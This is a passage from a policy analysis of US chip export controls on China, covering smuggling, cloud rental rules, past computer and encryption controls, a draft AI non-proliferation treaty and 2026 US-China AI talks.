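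Smuggling remains large even compared with rental. Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. A thousand H100s need one to two megawatts, so this would be at least 750,000 H100-equivalents, and more if many of the chips were newer. Epoch AI's median estimate, which runs only through the end of 2025, was 660,000.

### The provider as inspector

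A cloud provider charges by the hour, so unlike an exporter, it has to know how many chips each customer uses and for how long. It can refuse a customer, limit the number of chips or end a running job. Tang and Tran describe a "tiered cloud" in which only the most advanced chips would carry strict identity checks and limits on location, while ordinary computing stayed open. The experts they consulted thought this "quite doable" in foreign data centres, because the United States can attach conditions to the chips' export.

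In practice, the November rule requires data centres to check whether people or companies in China own or control a customer, directly or indirectly. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia warned its customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients.

A cloud customer can hide behind a shell company, just as a smuggler can. Tang and Tran mention reports of users linked to China who disguised their identities through intermediaries in countries with lax cloud rules. McQue (2026) reported in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that Megaspeed, the Singapore company from the smuggling cases, is also suspected of selling remote access to Chinese companies. A shell company that rents chips is somewhat easier to catch than one that buys them, because it has to keep paying and logging in for months and could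 make a mistake each time.

Checks depend on the provider being willing to do them and its government allowing them. The United States has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter limits on chips, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Malaysia, which has attracted over $34 billion of data-centre investment, has promised not to let anyone use the country to get around export controls. These threats would have little effect on a government already under American sanctions, or on a provider that uses Huawei's chips.

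### Can a provider tell what its chips are doing?

A cloud provider can learn a lot about how its customers use its chips without reading their data. In ordinary training, thousands of chips work in step for weeks and exchange large amounts of data at regular intervals. When a company runs a chatbot, small groups of chips work independently, and the load rises and falls with the number of users.

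Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from running a model, because the model spends much of its training time producing answers, as it would for users. When a company uses one model to generate training data for another, the chips do the same work as when they run the model for users. Customers can also encrypt their work inside recent Nvidia chips, which keeps the cloud provider from reading it.

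The November rule makes the problem more pressing by exempting commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show someone. ByteDance is one of the world's largest users of such systems, and Alibaba runs huge online shops, so both have a legitimate reason to rent many chips without a licence. The same chips could train a language model at night. To detect this, a provider would have to monitor use continuously, or an inspector would have to examine the programs themselves.

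A customer can also split its work among several providers so that each sees only a harmless part. The rule adds up the compute of data centres linked to work as one, but a customer might rent just under the threshold at each of ten unconnected sites. Splitting the work is practical for running a model but less so for training, even with methods like DiLoCo.

Some of the experts Tang and Tran consulted concluded that if a job can be split ten ways, the threshold for scrutiny has to be ten times lower. That would reduce it from 760 H100s to 76, fewer than ten standard servers, and bring many universities and start-ups under supervision. To recognise a divided job, providers would also have to compare payments, login times and patterns of use across accounts, most of them belonging to people who had done nothing wrong, and possibly share this data with competitors.

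### Does rental preserve control or give it away?

*Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) makes a broader case for supplying compute abroad, arguing that a country gains influence over how others use computing power by providing much of the world's supply, and that withholding it encourages them to find another supplier. Egan would keep frontier training in the United States and its closest allies, offer less powerful computing to partners, and deny China anything that brings a meaningful military advantage. Nvidia also argues that American infrastructure has to win worldwide, though it has an obvious commercial interest in saying so.

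The House committee wants the law to treat remote access as an export. Josh Gottheimer, the Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the Cloud Security Act, complained of adversaries "simply renting what they can't buy". This objection is strong when the controls are meant to stop someone from training a model, since a rented chip trains it just as well as an owned one.

Renting makes training much cheaper for a terrorist or criminal group. Renting the 400 H100s from the earlier example for 100 days would cost $2.9 million, assuming $3 per chip per hour, compared with about $14 million to buy them. But an unknown customer who wants 400 chips for three months stands out, and a provider that checks identities has a fair chance of stopping them. A customer who wants a single server to run a downloaded model looks like thousands of others. The November rule would not cover either rental, because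 it targets companies from particular countries and rentals above 760 H100s.

Egan's argument is strongest for a small state that makes no chips. If the state rents from a data centre in the United States or an allied country, the provider can monitor its use and cut it off, and the state can't seize the hardware. The provider has less control if the data centre is on the state's own territory, because the government could take over the building. For example, the United States could enforce its laws on the Nvidia chips promised to the United Arab Emirates, 500,000 a year under a May 2025 deal, only as long as the Emirati government cooperated.

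Large-scale rental gives Chinese developers much of the computing power that the controls are meant to deny them. ByteDance's chips in Malaysia alone are equivalent to about two thirds of what Huawei could make in 2026 with Chinese HBM. Cutting off access would slow Chinese developers down and reduce the number of users they can serve, particularly at the frontier. They could still train models like Kimi K2.5 with chips they already own or, under the current threshold, with chips they can still rent without a licence.

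## What have chip export controls achieved so far?

The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China for just over four years. In that time China's share of the world's computing power has shrunk, while its best models have stayed within months of the American ones. The rules changed so often that it is hard to say how much of either result they caused.

### Thresholds and redesigned chips

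The rules of 7 October 2022 required a licence for chips that had both a total processing performance of at least 4,800 and a connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100, its flagship from 2020, only just reached both limits, so Nvidia slowed the connection to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result in China as the A800. It later slowed the H100's connection too and sold that version in China as the H800, which was just as fast as the H100 at the arithmetic AI uses. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

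In October 2023 BIS stopped exempting chips with slow connections to other chips, which made the A800 and H800 illegal to sell to China. It also added limits on performance per square millimetre of silicon. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a total processing performance of 2,368, just under one of the new limits, 2,400. The H20 is a poor chip for training, but its memory is faster than the H100's, so it is good at inference, which means running finished models. This became more valuable once reasoning models made inference a larger share of AI computing.

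| Chip | Arithmetic compared with an H100 | When Nvidia could sell it to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 32% | until autumn 2022 |
| A800 | 32% | until October 2023 |
| H800 | 100% | until October 2023 |
| H20 | 15% | until April 2025, and again from mid-2025 with a licence |
| H200 | 100% | from January 2026 with a licence |

When a threshold is published, chip designers know exactly how much performance to remove. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, projected that China would have about 4.6 million AI chips by the end of 2025. About 2.7 million of them, almost 60%, would be chips that Nvidia had modified for the Chinese market. The projection was too high for one of these chips, the H20, because the government interrupted its sales, but the modified chips clearly supplied much of China's compute.

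### Two years of reversals

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, days before leaving office. The rule would have controlled exports of certain model weights as well as chips. After companies and allied governments protested, the Trump administration decided not to enforce it, but BIS formally removed most of it, including the control on weights, only in November 2026. Morrison Foerster notes that until then it was unclear which parts still applied.

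The Trump administration reversed its policy on the H20 more quickly. It halted sales in April 2025 and told Nvidia three months later that it could resume shipments, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. But by then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended in July 2025.

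In January 2026 the administration went much further and opened the way for sales of the H200 to China. The H200 does as much arithmetic as an H100 and has more memory, and its total processing performance is more than three times the limit set in 2022. According to Tang and Tran, sales to China could not exceed half of comparable sales to American users, buyers had to prevent unauthorised remote use, and the chips had to pass through a testing laboratory in the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. Some researchers thought this would allow China to buy just under a million H200s, which would have nearly doubled the 1.16 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025.

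Chinese regulators then did more than American ones to keep the chips out. They reportedly approved imports selectively and sometimes made buyers take a minimum share of Chinese chips too. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). China let in the first deliveries for ByteDance and Tencent in August. Reportedly, the United States had licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but most had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

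Sales then rose quickly and stopped. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of these licensed products to China in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At around $30,000 per chip, that would be about 80,000 H200s, slightly more than the Grok 4 calculation requires. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping them.

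### Who decides how strict the controls are?

Between April 2025 and November 2026 the US government tightened its policy on chip sales to China twice and loosened it twice. A chip sold during a few permissive months keeps working for years, so tightening the policy later doesn't undo the effect of those sales. Frequent changes also give Chinese buyers a reason to stockpile whenever they can.

Enforcement depended heavily on a few people. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people with knowledge of the matter in reporting that Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the remote-access rule of November 2026.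 Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal over Huang. Officials had known about the rental loophole for years, so the scandal seems to have changed the politics more than the evidence did.

As of December 2026, Nvidia's newest chips remain off limits to China. The United States has approved sales of the H200 there, but Nvidia has halted them. Large chip rentals to Chinese companies need a licence. Exports to five more countries also need one, though according to Morrison Foerster, buyers there with American parent companies are exempt as long as the exporter reports the sale. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the licensing rule would reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's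 exit* (2026). With that much revenue at stake, Nvidia will presumably press for another change.

### China's total compute

Chinese companies' own stock of AI chips slightly more than doubled each year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock more than tripled.

Estimating how much of the shortfall is due to the controls requires guessing what China would have bought without them. Nvidia said in November 2023 that China and other restricted destinations had consistently brought in 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. If China had kept a fifth of the world's compute, it would have had about 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The customs-based estimate of 2 million is half of that. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China can use about 2.8 million, including smuggled chips and cloud services, with a range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. At the top of that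 range, the controls would not have reduced China's compute at all. Otherwise, they may have reduced it by 30% to 70%, depending on whether one counts what Chinese companies can use or only what they officially own.

China's shortage of AI chips is probably not due to a lack of buildings or electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China, compared with 56 in the United States. China has over 40% as much capacity as the United States but, by the customs-based estimate, only about 14% as much AI compute. Many of the Chinese data centres hold ordinary servers, but that alone cannot explain so large a difference.

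### The largest Chinese sites

Huawei runs one of China's largest AI data centres in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that it contains about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to identify the buildings with enough cooling equipment for AI chips and to look for signs of operation, such as moving fans and water vapour above the cooling towers. They worked out which chips Huawei could have installed from its sales four months before each building opened.

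The largest AI data centre in the world by compute, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much, which puts Horinger at 7%. The gap has two parts. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives the site 170 megawatts for its computing equipment, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gives Colossus 2 about 946. Horinger therefore has 18% as much power, and it gets about 40% as much compute from each megawatt:

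0.18 × 0.40 ≈ 0.07

China could close the first part of the gap by putting more chips in one place, but the second requires better chips.

Horinger may not be China's largest site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that another site in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by ByteDance, has 123,000 H100-equivalents, or 11% of Colossus 2. It reached that size in December 2025, 10 to 15 months after the largest American site, which passed that level between September 2024 and February 2025. China has since fallen further behind, because the size of the largest American site has doubled about every seven months, by Epoch AI's count. The Ulanqab site should grow to 388,000 H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2027. If the trend continues, the largest American site will have about 3 million by then.

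Even so, these sites are large enough to train strong models. Horinger could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 90 days at the efficiency assumed earlier, or 180 days at half that efficiency. ByteDance's rented chips in Malaysia, equivalent to 82,000 H100s, provide as much computing power as Horinger. Comparing only sites in China therefore underestimates the computing power that a Chinese developer has been able to use in one place.

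### The quality of Chinese models

The controls have had the least visible effect on model quality. Most estimates put the best Chinese models three to eight months behind the American ones. The dashboard *US vs China* quotes Stanford University's AI Index 2026, which found a gap of 2.7 percentage points between the two countries' top models. In early 2023 the gap was between 17.5 and 31.6 points, depending on the test. Some of that narrowing probably comes from the tests themselves, because scores bunch together when most models can answer most questions. This bunching is less likely to explain the short lags in months.

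| Outcome | China compared with the United States |
|---|---|
| Total AI compute | about a seventh |
| Largest known site | about a tenth |
| Best models | three to eight months behind |

Better training methods and distillation help a country with a seventh of the compute stay this close. The controls also took time to have an effect. DeepSeek V3 came out at the end of 2024, more than two years after the first rules, but its developer trained it on chips that those rules allowed. Chinese models were unlikely to show the full effect of the October 2023 rules before 2025.

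A chip shortage may show up more clearly in how many customers a company can serve. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Lower prices and a weaker market for business software in China must explain part of the gap. But a company short of chips has to choose between training its next model and serving paying users, and several Chinese firms seem to have put training first.

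### Four readings of the record

Supporters say the controls have given the United States more time. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that Huawei can't close the gap with Nvidia, and that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would have given it more compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. The H200 claim fits Epoch AI's figures, since three million H200s would be more than three times Huawei's output for the year. The article also claims that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027, which nobody expects, would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. That looks exaggerated, because a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be 88 million H100-equivalents, almost four times what Nvidia makes this year.

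CNAS judged in 2025 that smuggling had probably "significantly undermined" the controls. New trade data also suggest this. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. But CNAS wants the controls better enforced, not ended. Its judgment is compatible with the supporters' view, because controls can be widely evaded and still leave China with only half the chips it wanted.

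A more fundamental criticism is that the controls sped up China's efforts to do without American technology. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". In 2025 a Huawei executive said that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American curbs, according to Geopolitechs. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and have begun to train them. Nvidia and Huawei both have an obvious interest in this argument, but some evidence supports it. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of new AI compute in China in 2025, after sales of the H20 stopped.

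However, China was trying to replace foreign chips well before 2022. It set up a national semiconductor fund in 2014, and Huawei launched its first Ascend 910 in 2019. When the United States loosened the controls and offered the H200, Beijing rejected most of the chips, and Tang and Tran conclude that the offer did not appear to change China's plans. A defender of Huang's view could reply that the offer came too late, because by 2026 four years of restrictions had already convinced Beijing that it could not rely on American suppliers. Huawei was also less independent than it looked, since the 910C, the main chip at Horinger, relied largely on foreign dies and memory.

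Harithas argues instead that national totals are the wrong measure, because China does not need as many chips as the United States if it can concentrate enough of them in one laboratory to match the largest American training runs. Harithas expected China to do this, first with clusters of 100,000 chips and later with 300,000 to 500,000 or more. So far China has publicly reached only the first step, though it apparently had the chips to do more. By Cottier and Bye's figures, Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, and only 11% of them went to Horinger. Together, the chips sold would equal about 690,000 H100s, or 60% of Colossus 2.

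Either the Chinese government has not tried to concentrate its compute, or it has done so in secret. Harithas thinks China would have good reason to hide a large cluster, for example next to an aluminium smelter that already uses a lot of electricity. If the government hasn't tried, the present size of Chinese sites is weak evidence of what it could do in an emergency. Moving several hundred thousand chips would be slow and would take them away from paying customers, but it wouldn't require any new imports.

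### What would settle the argument?

The restrictions of November 2026 are an unusually good test of whether export controls work. Michael Parekh, a technology commentator, notes that Washington and the American laboratories acted against smuggling, rental and distillation in the same month, and he estimates the American lead at nine months, up from three to six. The new rule can't have caused that change, because developers trained the models now on sale before it existed. Its effects should begin to appear in the second half of 2027. In the earlier example of a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, a complete freeze on new chips lengthened the lag by 4 to 12 months. If the lag of Chinese models grows by about that much, compute was holding them back and the controls work when officials enforce them.

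If the lag stays the same, chips may still be getting through, or Chinese developers may not need many more of them. An audit of Nvidia's sales and its customers' data centres would help to show which explanation is right, as would reliable figures for the compute behind Chinese models. If the lag grows, it will be hard to tell whether the cause is the loss of chips or the loss of American models' outputs. Researchers could compare developers that distilled heavily, such as Alibaba, with any that did not.

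The argument about self-reliance would gain support if Chinese companies kept choosing Huawei's chips when regulators let them buy Nvidia's freely, or if Chinese factories had expanded faster after each new restriction than before it. A test of Harithas' view would be whether any single Chinese training run exceeds 10^27 FLOP, about twice the size of Grok 4's. Tests on unpublished questions are the best measure for all of these arguments, because their scores are harder to inflate.

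### Earlier controls on computers

The United States and its allies had tried to restrict computing power before. From 1949 they coordinated controls on trade with the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, which later added computers to its lists. Soviet engineers copied IBM's machines, and smugglers brought in others. In 1983 Swedish and West German customs officers seized parts of an American VAX computer that a chain of front companies was sending to the Soviet Union. Soviet computing still stayed years behind, though central planning probably held it back at least as much as the embargo did.

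CoCom dissolved in 1994, but the United States kept its own limits on exporting high-performance computers, which are useful for designing nuclear weapons and breaking codes. It measured their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1995 the Clinton administration required a licence to sell a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a military buyer in countries such as China and Russia, or above 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian one. Ordinary computers soon reached these speeds. In 1999 Apple advertised its new desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, as so fast that the government classed it as a weapon. The government kept raising the limit, which roughly doubled every year and reached 190,000 MTOPS by 2002, 95 times the military limit of 1995.

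*Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford University study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart, sets out when export controls on computers make sense. Some important military work must require computers above a certain level of performance, and hostile countries must be able to do that work. It must also be possible to control computers at that level, which is hard when they are small, cheap and sold by thousands of dealers.

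By the end of the decade it was no longer clear that the last condition held. In December 2000 the US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* that a country could link many uncontrolled computers together to exceed the performance limit. Restrictions also gave buyers a reason to build their own computers. When the United States would not sell India the Cray supercomputer it wanted in the late 1980s, India set up a new research centre. By 1991 it had built a parallel computer, the PARAM 8000, from commercially available processors.

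### Encryption

The controls on encryption failed faster. Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long number, can read it. For most of the 1990s, American companies could generally export mass-market products only with keys of up to 40 bits, which intelligence agencies could break. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, used spare computers at several institutions to search through these values, and in eight days he found the key to a message from the export version of Netscape's web browser. Three years later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key, which has 65,536 times as many possible values, in 56 hours. Foreign customers had little reason to buy products with such weak encryption.

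Stronger encryption software was crossing borders anyway. Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. Supporters later printed the program's code in books, which anyone could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. A 1999 survey by Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The US government lifted most of its restrictions on encryption exports in January 2000.

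In 2015, after the policy had ended, researchers discovered that many web servers still accepted the weak export-strength keys and that attackers could trick browsers into using them. They named the flaw FREAK.

### How well does the comparison hold?

Controls on AI chips have already repeated part of the history of the 1990s. The October 2023 rules covered Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, and Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China. Huawei's strategy is also to link many weaker chips, and methods such as DiLoCo may extend this to chips at different sites. The threshold has gone up too. The January 2026 rule allows licences for chips with a total processing performance of up to 21,000, more than four times the 2022 limit.

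The biggest difference between today's chip controls and the computer controls of the 1990s is supply. Dozens of companies made computers in the 1990s, and buyers could link cheap ones together because factories produced millions of them. A country that wants advanced AI chips today needs TSMC, one of three memory makers and machines from ASML, or many years to replace them. India's solution in 1991 would not have worked if the processors had also been subject to export controls.

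AI developers also use far more computing power than weapons designers did. American scientists designed their first hydrogen bombs with computers much weaker than a modern phone, so limits on computers could only slow a weapons programme and make its designs less refined. A developer trying to keep up with frontier AI needs several times more compute every year, so it falls further behind if its supply stays the same. Export controls on AI chips are therefore better suited to preserving a lead than the earlier controls on computers were.

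Encryption software is a good comparison for model weights, though a poor one for chips. The software was small, anyone could copy it, and it ran on hardware people already owned. An open model's weights are much larger and need a more expensive computer, but they can be sent abroad just as easily. The Diffusion Rule's control on weights covered only unpublished ones, so it would not have stopped anyone from publishing a model.

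If the aim is to keep a particular capability from spreading, AI chips are in one respect harder to control than the computers of the 1990s. Officials then could raise the limit as ordinary computers improved and still restrict the most powerful ones. With AI, the limit has to fall as better training methods reduce the computing power needed for the same capability. If that amount fell threefold each year, the present threshold for rentals, about 760 H100s, would have to fall to about 250 after one year and 85 after two.

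## Could the United States and China enforce non-proliferation together?

American export controls treat China as the main country to keep chips from. If Beijing helped enforce common rules, the country that buys the most smuggled chips would be trying to stop the trade, and the main independent chip producer would be limiting its own output. Chinese police could shut down the vendors who now sell restricted chips openly. Beijing could also stop Chinese companies from publishing the weights of a dangerous model, which no American law can do.

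About 82% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and China. The other 18% would be about 7 million of 40 million H100-equivalents, so the two countries would still need help from other governments. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next-closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

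### MIRI's draft agreement

The MIRI plan for finding and supervising chips is part of a complete draft treaty that goes far beyond keeping one capability from spreading. The treaty would stop everyone, including the United States and China, from advancing towards AI that surpasses humans at everything until researchers know how to make such systems safe, which could take decades.

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, and each could veto any decision. A technical body under the council would keep the register of chips and propose changes to the limits. The draft sorts training runs by the compute they use.

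| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |

For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the data centre and approve the run in writing. The developer would have to show them its code and training data and use only methods from an approved list. A thousand H100s would reach the lower limit in under four hours and the upper limit in about 15 days.

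Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit training compute instead. They chose 10^24 FLOP because it was slightly below the compute used to train good models of mid-2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3×10^24. They set a separate limit for older models because developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by then, many with publicly available weights. A treaty can't recall copies already downloaded, but it could prevent anyone from improving them much.

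The main limit of 10^24 FLOP has quickly become less strict as training methods have improved. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a run of that size in December 2026 would achieve as much as one of about 4×10^24 FLOP in August 2025, which is more than DeepSeek-V3 used. The technical body could lower the limits at once in an emergency, but after 30 days the change would need the council's approval.

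### Why limit research as well as chips?

A treaty that limited only chips would gradually stop working, because better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Scher and colleagues are more worried about sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at the usual rate. Inspectors might get no warning of another invention like that. Researchers might also find a way to build AI that hardly needs special chips.

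The draft would therefore restrict research into more efficient training of general-purpose models, training spread across many sites, and better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Whistleblowers could get asylum abroad. Scher and colleagues think this oversight is manageable because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

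The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 provides some precedent for this. Under the act, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government used the law to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

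AI research would be harder to restrict than bomb design, because much of it is already public and an experiment may need only a few chips. Watching 5,000 people is also no longer enough, because AI systems now do a growing share of the leading laboratories' research. The draft lets existing models keep running, on the assumption that those of 2025 could not speed up AI development much. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once models can speed it up substantially, a treaty has to control how people use them as well as how they train new ones. That would be much more intrusive, because inspectors would need to know what the models were working on.

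### Inspections, enforcement and withdrawal

A member that suspected a secret site could ask for a challenge inspection. The country concerned would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto any inspection on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it. MIRI's version would work well enough against smaller countries, but the United States and China would have to rely on their own spies and satellites to check on each other.

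Enforcement would begin with diplomacy, sanctions, asset freezes and visa bans. If these failed, any member with credible evidence could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, chip seizures and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware.

A country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice. In that time it would have to disable or hand over its larger groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, and other members could still attack it if it then built forbidden systems. It's hard to imagine the United States or China disarming because a treaty required it. Scher and colleagues suggest stronger guarantees, such as switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips, or important data centres built in third countries that could confiscate them.

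### A narrower bargain

Hendrycks and colleagues propose non-proliferation only for terrorists and small rogue states. The great powers would keep AI capabilities of their own and restrain each other's most dangerous projects, mainly by threatening sabotage. They would make that standoff safer with formal understandings, inspections and perhaps joint off-switches. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a voluntary moratorium unrealistic because armed forces want the very capabilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

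Cooperation to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists has a good precedent. In 2004 the UN Security Council, including the United States and China, voted unanimously to require every country to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists, and neither power had to give up any of its own weapons. A similar agreement on AI could commit both countries to the safeguards Hendrycks and colleagues recommend against terrorists, starting with tracking chips.

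Joint enforcement would still require a real concession from China on open-weight models. A terrorist group needs only one copy of a model and a server to run it, so tracking chips would do little if Chinese companies kept publishing models with dangerous abilities. One step governments could take now, according to Scher and colleagues, is to set common standards for testing and releasing open-weight models, focused on risks such as biological weapons. Such standards would restrict one of the main ways Chinese companies compete with American ones. But a pathogen or a computer worm could easily reach China too, so Beijing has its own reasons to want the standards.

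### What nuclear non-proliferation achieved

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has 191 members. The United States and the Soviet Union were bitter Cold War rivals, but neither wanted more nuclear powers, and they drafted the treaty together and presented identical texts in 1967.

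Countries that renounced nuclear weapons got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would pursue disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 facilities, using some 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. American protection also mattered a great deal. South Korea and Taiwan started nuclear weapons programmes but abandoned them under pressure from the United States, which they depended on for their defence.

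The treaty did not stop every country from seeking nuclear weapons, including some of its own members. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built bombs. India's first test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Iraq was a member and accepted inspections, but inspectors discovered its secret enrichment programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. It has not disarmed despite sanctions.

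Four new nuclear powers in more than 50 years is a fairly good record for non-proliferation. The same number of failures could ruin an AI regime, because a developer with a model, unlike a country with a bomb, can give everyone else a copy.

### How do AI chips differ from uranium?

AI chips are in many more places than nuclear material. If just 5% of the world's 40 million H100-equivalents were kept in groups of 100, inspectors would have 20,000 sites to cover, nearly 30 times as many as the IAEA monitors. Moving the chips into fewer, larger data centres would help, but officials would have to find the chips first.

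Civilian and military uses are also harder to separate for AI than for nuclear technology. Fuel for most nuclear power stations contains up to 5% uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction, while weapons usually need about 90%, and inspectors can measure the difference. The same AI chip can run a shopping assistant or train a hacking model, so inspectors have no such difference to measure. The civilian uses of AI are also worth far more than those of enriched uranium, so chip owners and governments would resist restrictions more strongly.

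Nuclear work is also easier to detect than AI training. Inspectors can wipe surfaces with a cloth and find microscopic particles of enriched uranium, and instruments around the world pick up the shock from an underground test. A large training run produces a file, and it uses a lot of electricity, as any busy data centre does.

In some ways, chips would be easier to control than nuclear materials. Only a few companies can make the best chips, while more than a dozen countries mine uranium. Chips also fail or become obsolete much sooner than plutonium, which remains usable in weapons for thousands of years.

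The biggest problem may be the time it would take to negotiate an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons in 1991. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, it would fall nearly 20,000-fold during talks of that length.

### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

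Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, as Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. When Xi visited Washington in September, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

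The two governments used different names for the dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes the White House calling it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council calling it the "AI Dialogue". Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence", whereas MIRI uses the word for systems far beyond human ability. Anyone drafting a treaty to ban superintelligence would first have to agree on what the word means.

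The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that the September meeting had produced "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). The leaders also disagree about the danger. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reported that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that AI must develop under human control.

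Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how this would work.

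Neither government announced limits on training, inspections of data centres or joint action against smuggling. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that AI chips and export controls remained in dispute. The American rule against renting large numbers of chips to Chinese companies took effect on the day of the meeting.

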